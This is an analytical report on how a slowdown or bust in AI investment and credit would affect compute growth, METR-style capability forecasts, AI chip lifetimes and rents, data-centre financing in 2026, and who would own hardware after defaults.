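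Across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the biggest one short of data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

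Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and they inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The flattening also matters for their forecasts, because the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven when they allowed the benefit of extra compute to shrink with scale.

### From slower compute to later milestones

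Whitfill and colleagues based their main projection on OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs up to 2030. They assumed that these costs would then keep growing at their 2029–30 rate and that chips would keep improving as before. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

If compute growth slows, an AI that can complete a one-month task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80 percent of the time arrives about seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

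A simpler example shows how sensitive the time horizon is to compute growth. Suppose R&D compute has been growing fourfold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every seven months. If compute growth then falls to 1.4-fold a year, the new doubling time is

7 × ln 4 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 29 months

AI would take 2.6 years to progress from one-day tasks to one-month tasks (about 21 working days) at the old pace, and 10.5 years at the new pace.

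These inputs are illustrative. Fourfold growth is close to the recent trend in training compute for leading models, and 1.4-fold is slightly more than a flat budget would buy as chips improve. The seven-month doubling time is out of date. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Starting from 89 days, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about a year once compute growth slows.

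However, the faster trend is hard to reconcile with the model, which attributes all growth in the time horizon to growth in compute. For the doubling time to drop from seven months to 89 days, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to almost 28-fold a year. Leading developers' spending on compute has been growing only three- or fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Whitfill and colleagues' measure of R&D compute leaves out the compute these models use to answer questions. If reasoning brought a one-off jump, capability growth could return to the older trend even without a bust.

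Some of the acceleration could also come from how METR measures task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth measured over the easier range would be a poor guide to later growth.

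The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift the date of a milestone by about eight months if the doubling time were seven months, and by almost three years if it were 29 months.

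### A slowdown compared with a bust

The proportional rule gives the growth rate that AI progress eventually settles at after compute growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to that rate because, at recent growth rates, half of the adjustment takes only months. After a large slowdown, half of the adjustment would take years.

This follows from the paper's second equation. Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.95, which matches the ratio the paper cites for OpenAI. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, experiments still improve methods quickly at first, because the developer has far more experimental compute than when it developed most of its existing methods.

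| Period | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 7 months |
| First year | 15 months |
| Second year | 20 months |
| Third year | 23 months |
| Eventually | 29 months |

Over those three years the time horizon would grow almost fourfold, compared with 35-fold on the old trend and 2.4-fold if the slowdown had taken full effect immediately.

The rule fails completely if compute shrinks, because it then implies that AI gets worse, even though finished models keep working and researchers do not forget their methods. The second equation handles this case better. Suppose a developer permanently loses half its R&D compute overnight and splits the rest between training and experiments in the same proportions as before. With the same values of β and λ, its largest new model would be weaker than its best existing one for about 18 months, until better methods made up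 for the smaller training run. The frontier would stall for that long and then advance slowly.

This calculation covers only one developer with less equipment, and neither equation includes debt, bankruptcy or the sale of equipment. In a credit crisis, some developers might fail in the middle of a training run while others bought or rented their chips cheaply. The frontier depends on whoever has the best combination of compute and methods, so it could keep advancing even while the industry's total R&D compute fell. It could also stall for longer if the crisis broke up the most capable research teams.

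### Longer lead times

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even without a crash, because larger projects take longer to build.

| Size of investment | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
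| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new, advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. They expect investors to proceed in steps, because the returns are too uncertain for anyone to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see how much money the resulting products make before deciding whether to continue. Longer lead times would therefore delay each new round of investment.

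When Edelman and Ho were writing, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which they estimated was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

The delay would have a moderate effect on the time horizon. If each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, compute growth would fall from about 2.9-fold to 2-fold a year. Under the proportional rule, the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 11. Edelman and Ho also note that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their compute to training.

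So far in 2026, neither OpenAI nor the largest cloud companies have followed this forecast in their spending. One year cannot refute a forecast that runs to 2035, but companies have signed contracts for equipment and buildings years ahead, which suggests that they are less inclined to wait for returns between steps than Edelman and Ho assumed. These commitments keep compute growing quickly for now, but they also put much more money at risk if the returns disappoint.

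Edelman and Ho accept that lead times may grow less than they expect, perhaps only four months for each tenfold increase. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical.

Lead times would also delay the effects of a bust. If investors stopped approving new projects tomorrow, many data centres already under construction would still open, much as British railway spending peaked two years after share prices did. The shortage of computing power would come later and could outlast the crisis, since a chip factory cancelled in a bust would take four or five years to complete once investors returned.

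### AI that speeds up its own research

Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if human researchers also contribute to better methods. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, provided staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Hiring would probably slow in a bust as well, which would bring the reduction back towards 50 percent.

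AI assistance could make a bigger difference, because it can increase the amount of research work much faster than hiring can. In the version of the model with researchers, compute growth of 1.4-fold and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year give a doubling time of about 25 months. If AI made the total amount of research work grow threefold a year instead, the doubling time would be about 16 months. (This version starts from a doubling time of nearly nine months rather than seven.)

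METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research and development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

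The main published measurement of the recent speed-up uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

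METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer.

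Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Training compute also contributes to progress, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research work and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and experimental compute grows no faster than before, research work must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold increase is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

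Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the staff's figure may be weaker independent support than it looks. The calculation also starts from METR's estimate, so its result would be much smaller if the true acceleration were 1.4-fold or if AI had caused only part of the speedup.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that AI did cause less of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but experiments account for most R&D compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

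software progress ∝ (research work)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

After allowing for growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

In Greenblatt's equation, a bust that halved R&D compute would slow software progress by about 27 percent if the amount of research work stayed the same. But AI systems that do research also need chips. If the cut halved the amount of research work too, software progress would slow by 50 percent. A developer could keep these systems running by cutting experiments further, but would then have less compute for testing their ideas.

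The equation also assumes that enough research work can always make up for missing compute, which may be too optimistic. If every new idea requires a large experiment, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research work can replace compute, but they had data from only four laboratories. The data end in 2024, so they don't cover the acceleration that METR describes.

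METR's finding therefore weakens the claim that progress must slow in proportion to compute, but it does not show that progress could continue without more compute, let alone speed up under the conditions Cunningham and colleagues set out. Anthropic's compute spending was still growing quickly while METR measured its progress, so the company has not yet tested whether AI researchers can keep up the pace on a fixed compute budget.

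### Forecasts that allow for a crash

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a crash only briefly. It includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and calls them all plausible. In the slowest, AI progress stalls soon after 2025, and by 2030 AI can quickly do various tasks that take people hours, but it makes unpredictable mistakes and needs a lot of human help.

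Possible causes of this stall include a "significant drop in AI investment", diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to compute and a lack of breakthroughs in method. The scenario does not give the size of the drop in investment or separate its effect from those of the other causes. METR's results suggest that the stall had not begun by October 2026, at least at Anthropic. A bust that began now would therefore leave the world with more capable AI than the scenario describes, even if progress then stopped.

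In online discussions, some people who follow AI forecasts say that a crash would make them expect advanced AI to arrive later. They think a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI depends on rapid growth in compute and the number of researchers, and investors pay for both. One of them contrasts AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of money would hardly have slowed the phone's development.

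Others expect little effect, at least at first. Some point to the largest cloud companies' steady income, though this argument was more convincing before those companies borrowed so much to build data centres. Past investment has also committed the industry to a lot of future compute, so a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to affect AI models. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. This argument reassured at least one person who had feared a vicious circle of falling investment and slowing progress.

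The cause of a crash could also change a forecast. If investors sold because new models had disappointed customers, forecasters would have reason to expect slower progress even from developers with plenty of money. If the cause was a conflict over Taiwan, new export controls or one company's failure, the crash would provide little evidence about the technology, and forecasters would only need to allow for the lost compute.

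On the shortest timelines, a bust would have little time to affect AI progress. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Data centres already under construction would still be opening then, even if investors had stopped paying for new ones. But the extrapolation depends on the assumption that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If compute for experiments limits that process, progress will take longer, and a fall in investment will have more time to affect it.

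## AI hardware and credit markets in 2026

The amount of computing power available after an AI bust would depend on how long existing chips stay useful and whether companies can still borrow to buy more. In autumn 2026, chips from 2020 were still earning money, but lenders became wary of the weaker data-centre companies.

### How long AI chips last

People who argue about how long an AI chip lasts often confuse three events. The chip can break, its owner's accountants can write its value down to zero, or the rent it earns can fall below the cost of running it.

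Few chips seem to break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from NCSA, an American supercomputing centre that ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips (launched in 2020) for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. NCSA replaced six chips in all, an annual rate of 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two failures, so the true rate could be several times higher.

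Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s implies a much higher failure rate of 9 percent a year. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, about 57 percent of the chips would survive six years at that rate, compared with 95 percent at NCSA's rate for H100s.

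Cloud companies have kept chips for longer than six years. Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight years. Both dropped the older K80 after about seven years. The chips still worked, but they had become slow, and Nvidia's newest software no longer supported the V100's design. However, demand was growing fast during this period, and owners might retire chips sooner in a glut.

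Hyperscalers spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the investor Michael Burry claimed in November 2025 that this was too long and would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His reason was that Nvidia now releases a new design roughly every year. Some critics put the life of a heavily used chip at one to three years, but Zeoli traces that estimate to a single post quoting an unnamed engineer at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old chips were in full use.

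Zeoli accepts a six-year depreciation period but objects to charging the same amount every year, because a chip earns most when it is new. An H100 bought in late 2023 cost about $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Rented out 70 percent of the time at the going rate, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns about $12,000 a year for three more years, half of its lifetime income will have come in the first two years. Straight-line depreciation is $6,667 a year, which is 21 percent of the first year's income and 56 percent of the last year's.

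This method makes profits look better than they are while the industry is growing, because most of the chips are new. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31 percent of the cash that chips earn when the stock of chips grows by 50 percent a year, and 40 percent when the stock does not grow. If spending levelled off, reported profit margins would therefore fall by about nine percentage points, even if no customer left and no chip failed. Investors could easily mistake that fall for weakening demand.

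The supply of computing power depends mostly on how long chips can earn more than they cost to run. Amazon rented out A100 chips for $4.10 an hour in 2020. They now rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for space in a data centre. Rents could therefore fall by another 60 to 75 percent before an owner saved money by switching the chips off. H100s rented for about $2.75 an hour in September, and if they cost the same to run, their rent could fall by about 85 percent. British railways in the 1840s could withstand a smaller fall, since their revenue was only about twice their running costs.

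A chip can be worth running even if its buyer may never recover the purchase price. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and is rented out 70 percent of the time at $2.75 an hour. It earns about $14,400 a year after running costs and recovers its price in less than three years. If the rent halves, it still earns about $6,000 a year, so the owner is better off keeping it on, but recovering the price takes nearly seven years, longer than accountants expect the chip to last.

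Trained models lose value much faster than the chips that run them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks and fell by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues stress that their estimates do not apply to hardware. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than large companies with negotiated contracts.

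Their results do suggest that a bust could help AI developers in one way. In their estimates, a model loses its share faster when rivals' models improve faster. If a lack of money slowed progress across the frontier, existing models would stay competitive for longer, and developers could earn more from each one before having to replace it.

### What remains when the chips are old

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre. Under the BIS rule of thumb, $7.5 billion goes on equipment that lasts six years and $2.5 billion on a building and power supply that last 25. If both lose value evenly, after six years the equipment is worth nothing on paper and the building and power supply are worth $1.9 billion. Anyone who wanted a modern data centre on the site would have to pay for most of it again.

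A failed data centre's power supply may be worth more than it cost. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a digest of financial reporting, describes American regulators who refuse to connect new data centres unless they bring their own power. The neocloud Nscale has a site near London that may have to wait until the 2030s for electricity from the grid. Buying a failed data centre with a working connection would let a company skip such a wait, but this advantage would shrink in a deep bust because fewer companies would be in the queue.

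Greenstein, the Harvard economist who expects these sites to have a short life, worries mainly that they will be hard to convert to other uses. Most data centres need to be close to their users so that signals arrive quickly. He told Transformer that a former telephone-directory printing plant in Chicago now houses a data centre, but that it is much harder to think of a new use for an AI site in the middle of Louisiana. Another expert suggested mining cryptocurrency, at a tiny fraction of the site's original value.

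Distance matters much less if the site keeps doing AI work. A reader of Transformer's article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start an answer. The extra travel time could spoil a live conversation, but it would make little difference to most other uses. Ornn, a company that compiles chip rental prices, adds in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that much of today's heaviest work, such as running AI agents for hours, tolerates delay. Remote data centres can therefore serve AI customers well, but they have few other uses if demand for AI falls. Dark fibre was more flexible because it could carry any kind of internet traffic.

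Perez's comparison of data centres to steel plants is about the wider economy. AI companies sell their product over an internet that already exists, so their data centres do not open up markets for other businesses as railways did. This is a good reason to doubt that abandoned data centres would set off a general boom. It matters less to an AI developer that needs cheap computing power, because a data centre sold in a bankruptcy can still supply it.

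Customers have so far signed long contracts for old chips. In August 2026 CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. When a batch of its H100s came off an earlier contract, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. The company has an interest in publicising such deals, and it did not disclose the price of the A100 contract.

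Ornn also estimates that a five-year contract for an A100 costs 80 percent as much per hour as a one-month contract. The figure is 60 percent for an H100 and 54 percent for a B200, a much newer Nvidia chip. For the B200, this implies that rent in the fourth and fifth years will be only 31 percent of today's. These are analysts' estimates, not binding offers. They suggest that the chips will lose value steeply but will not be worthless in three years.

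Old chips remain useful partly because they are cheap enough to compete on simple work. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on whatever hardware is available. Ornn calculated that an A100 in constant use could run one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for $0.12 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.27 for an H100. The H100 is faster, but its higher rent more than cancels the gain. The two results come from different test set-ups, so the exact gap is uncertain. For another kind of model, the costs were about equal.

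### Rents in 2026

Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 by early 2025, according to Zeoli. The price of one-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38 percent in five months.

Rents for older chips also rose. Ornn's index of A100 spot rents (rents for immediate use) rose 20 percent between March and September 2026. Over the same months, the number of A100s listed grew by 13 percent, and the share of them being rented rose from 74 to 90 percent. Customers were therefore renting about 37 percent more A100 capacity in September than in March.

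| Chip and type of price | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, completed neocloud rentals | About $2.62 (mid-September) | $2.74 (mid-October) | +4.6% |
| B200, Ornn | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) | +40% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $5.52 (early September) | $6.62 (early December) | +20% |

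Indexes of H100 rental prices are not comparable with one another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) contrasts the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week. Customers may pay less than the advertised rate, and the two samples cover different providers. Changes within a single index are more informative than the level of any index.

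In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* reported that Anthropic was handing back chips. It also reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its data centres, had cut the rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) from $15.50 to about $11.

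A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers suspected some developers had committed to too much capacity. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes a well-known startup that was reselling computing power despite taking in tens of millions of dollars a month. Startups had signed long contracts to secure scarce chips, and they have to keep paying when the chips sit idle between training runs. Faisal adds that prices for multi-year rentals were falling.

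Companies that track chip rents saw no lasting fall. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, quotes researchers at two of them, Ornn and Silicon Data. Ornn recorded a single small dip, around the time new restrictions stopped many Chinese customers from using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The head of one neocloud estimated that the restrictions had returned perhaps one gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a serious glut. If he is right, part of the November surplus came from the restrictions and is weak evidence about demand for AI.

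The two accounts may also concern different contracts. A developer that needs chips this week will pay a high spot rent, but will not agree to the same rent for three years if it expects more chips to become available. Falling multi-year prices are the more worrying sign for new construction, because lenders rely on long contracts when deciding whether to finance a data centre.

Prices for AI models are a poor guide to the AI hardware and credit markets. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that chip rental prices and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026, although investors treat both as measures of demand. Tokens can get cheaper while chips get more expensive, because more efficient models produce more tokens per hour on the same chip.

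### How scarce credit can raise rents

A shortage of credit can push up rents for computing power, so high rents do not prove that the industry's finances are healthy. Suppose customers are renting all 100 available units and will want 150 next year at the current price. Builders plan to add 60, which would leave 10 idle and force rents down. But if lenders refuse to finance a quarter of those 60, only 145 units will exist, and customers will bid rents up.

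Owners of existing chips would then earn more while companies with half-built data centres were running out of money. But the same shortage of funding could lower rents if it also affected AI developers, many of which pay their rent with investors' money and would have to give up capacity if they could not raise more. Anthropic is less exposed than it was because its cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026.

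The credit squeeze can explain little of the rise in rents so far. Rents began to climb in late 2025, when borrowing was still easy. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, so projects that failed to find lenders in autumn 2026 would not have opened by December anyway. Growing demand and construction delays are more likely causes, and any shortage from the squeeze would come later.

### The credit squeeze

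New borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion worldwide in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Monthly totals can swing widely because a few very large deals make up much of the market, but other signs of trouble followed in October. Shares in data-centre companies fell sharply in the middle of the month, after the bank Barclays downgraded some of them (Kobie 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). At about the same time, the research firm Gartner warned that companies might have to write down $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure. Gartner believed that spending was outrunning revenue and that too many companies were trying to supply every layer of the technology (Dina 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

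CoreWeave was hit hardest. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week, and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent. Parekh cites a New York Times report that bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance of CoreWeave missing its payments. The company has $72 billion of liabilities and leases many of its data centres for 15 years or more, but its customers sign much shorter contracts. If those customers left or demanded lower prices, CoreWeave would still owe its landlords. Its chief executive called the market's reaction irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's chief executive defended the company.

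A yield of 15 percent makes new chips hard to pay for with borrowed money. Interest on the $40,000 chip in the earlier example would take $6,000 of the $14,400 it earned in a year. If rents halved, the borrower would have at most $1,200 a year left after interest to repay the loan itself.

Other builders had barely started. SB Energy, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls, had contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, but needed $174 billion to fulfil them. It had not yet completed a data centre, and it put its stock market listing on hold. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion or so its plans required. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned to have nearly 500,000.

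Data centre projects faced obstacles besides financing. By one firm's count, local opposition, lack of power and other problems had delayed, blocked or ended at least 47 large American projects during the year. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the planned American capacity credible. These problems also affect credit, because the owner of a data centre that opens late must keep paying interest before it collects any rent.

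Lenders had become choosy, but strong borrowers could still raise tens of billions of dollars. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, lists three deals from the last week of October. SpaceX borrowed $40 billion, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. The first two came to almost three times the September total for all AI borrowing, though the two counts may define AI debt differently.

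The share sell-off in the week to 20 November was the Nasdaq's steepest weekly fall since 2020 and wiped more than $4 trillion off the companies in the index. Croucher attributes it to several causes. Interest on ten-year US government debt was near 5 percent, the Federal Reserve was still raising rates, and Anthropic's stock market debut had made investors reconsider what AI companies were worth. Nvidia had also just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its shares fell 23 percent even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Share prices were already rebounding the following Monday, when Nvidia reinstated him.

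In its financial stability review, also from November, the European Central Bank was more concerned about debt than share prices. According to Croucher's summary of the review, most American hyperscalers were by then spending more cash than they generated. The bank warned that lenders could lose money on an overbuilt industry even if AI transforms the economy. It also found that the hyperscalers' profits had so far roughly kept pace with expectations.

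A slower boom might be safer. Ed Yardeni, a market analyst whom Ma quotes, thinks tighter credit will steer money towards better projects and make the boom last longer. Oxford Economics expects slower construction to ease inflation and long-term interest rates, which would help later borrowers. Both arguments assume that the slowdown stays mild, which it might not if a large neocloud defaulted and lenders withdrew from the others.

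### Forecasts and actual spending

Forecasters changed their minds in different directions within two months.

| Forecaster and date | What it forecasts | New forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | Capex of nine large cloud companies in 2027 | More than $1.5 trillion | Growth raised from 50% to 60% |
| SemiAnalysis, November | World spending on AI chips in 2030 | $923 billion | Lowered |
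| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Neoclouds' capex, 2027–2030 | $754.8 billion | Cut by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Capex of Microsoft and Amazon | – | Cut by 11% and 2% |

EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) explains that more expensive components are raising the price of AI servers. Some of the extra spending in TrendForce's higher forecast will therefore go to suppliers of scarce parts, and computing power may not rise in proportion.

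SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cut its forecast because revenue growth at the leading AI developers had slowed, financing had tightened, and American data centres with a combined capacity of 5.8 gigawatts were running late, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Slower revenue growth is potentially the most serious of these problems because it could reduce demand, while delays and tight credit limit supply.

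Bloomberg Intelligence mostly blamed supply for the cuts to capital-spending forecasts. Its analyst Mandeep Singh, quoted in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (Yam News, 2026), said that almost everything had favoured rapid expansion until mid-2026, including growing demand, early power contracts and eager lenders, but that nearly all of these conditions had since weakened. The smaller cuts for Microsoft and Amazon partly reflected a political push for tighter control of data centres after the November elections.

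The neoclouds' cut looks smaller beside the industry's total spending. It averages about $129 billion a year over the four-year forecast period given in CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). That is roughly 9 percent of what TrendForce expects the nine large companies to spend in 2027.

None of these forecasts describes a bust in capital spending. Bloomberg Intelligence expects combined spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40 percent in 2027 and by 7 to 9 percent in 2028, which would put it about 51 percent above its 2026 level. Ma also cites projections that five large companies will spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion a year until 2030. Under the stock-and-flow rule, the installed stock of chips would keep growing in either case, though by a smaller percentage each year.

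No hyperscaler had cut its spending because of the squeeze as of its late-October results, the latest that cover actual spending. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta kept to their plans, and Microsoft said its capex would accelerate even though supply delays had reduced its forecast for the year. Investors were displeased, and Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent, their worst day on record. Companies that rent out chips were still reporting strong demand. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, found that they described queues of customers stretching years ahead in the same week that analysts were lowering their forecasts.

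There were smaller signs of caution. Nvidia, which had invested in its own customers and backed their loans, said it would be "disciplined and selective" about doing so in future. Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's delayed site near London, although Nscale said their relationship had not changed. Apollo's chief economist suggested in early December that growth in the hyperscalers' AI capex might have peaked, according to CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). Spending could still set records for years after its growth rate peaks.

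The neoclouds have the most reason to cut spending, but investors had not abandoned them either. On the day their shares fell in response to Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in it. CoreWeave does not have to repay money raised by issuing shares, so this investment is safer for it than a loan, but the amount is small compared with the company's $72 billion of liabilities.

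### Why AI models do not show the effects yet

The credit squeeze is too recent to have affected what AI can do. Chips that a company could not borrow to buy in September 2026 would have been running in about spring 2027, and a data centre it could not borrow to build would have opened in late 2027 or 2028. The models released this autumn ran on equipment ordered well before the squeeze began, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up covers only the period until October.

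Construction delays may have an effect sooner than a shortage of loans. The 5.8 gigawatts of delayed American capacity is about three times what OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025. Some of it would have gone to leading developers, who must now wait or outbid other customers for existing chips. But many of these delays had to do with power, permits and suppliers, so they would have happened even if credit had been plentiful.

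If AI progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is expensive credit, late power connections, weaker revenue or a lack of new ideas. The most useful comparison may be between developers. Google owns most of its chips and can still borrow cheaply, while OpenAI depends on partners such as SB Energy and Oracle that have to raise money for each new site. If OpenAI's computing power fell behind its plans while Google's did not, finance would be a likely reason. Any gap that then opened between their models would give a first measure of how much the lost computing power mattered.

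## Who would own the computing power after an AI bust

When a company can no longer pay for its AI chips, someone else usually takes them over and keeps them running. Loans and leases determine who has the first claim. After that, ownership depends on who still has the money to buy them, which in late 2026 mostly means a few very large technology companies.

### How chips change hands

Neoclouds often set up a separate subsidiary to buy chips for one customer and borrow against that customer's contract. In March 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged an $8.5 billion loan of this kind. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

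CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists events that would put the subsidiary in default, including a missed payment, bankruptcy, a change of control and certain problems with important contracts. After a default, the lenders could take over the subsidiary's whole business, including its chips and its right to Meta's payments, because they have a claim on nearly all of its assets and on all of its shares. They could not normally recover a loss from the rest of CoreWeave, which guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts".

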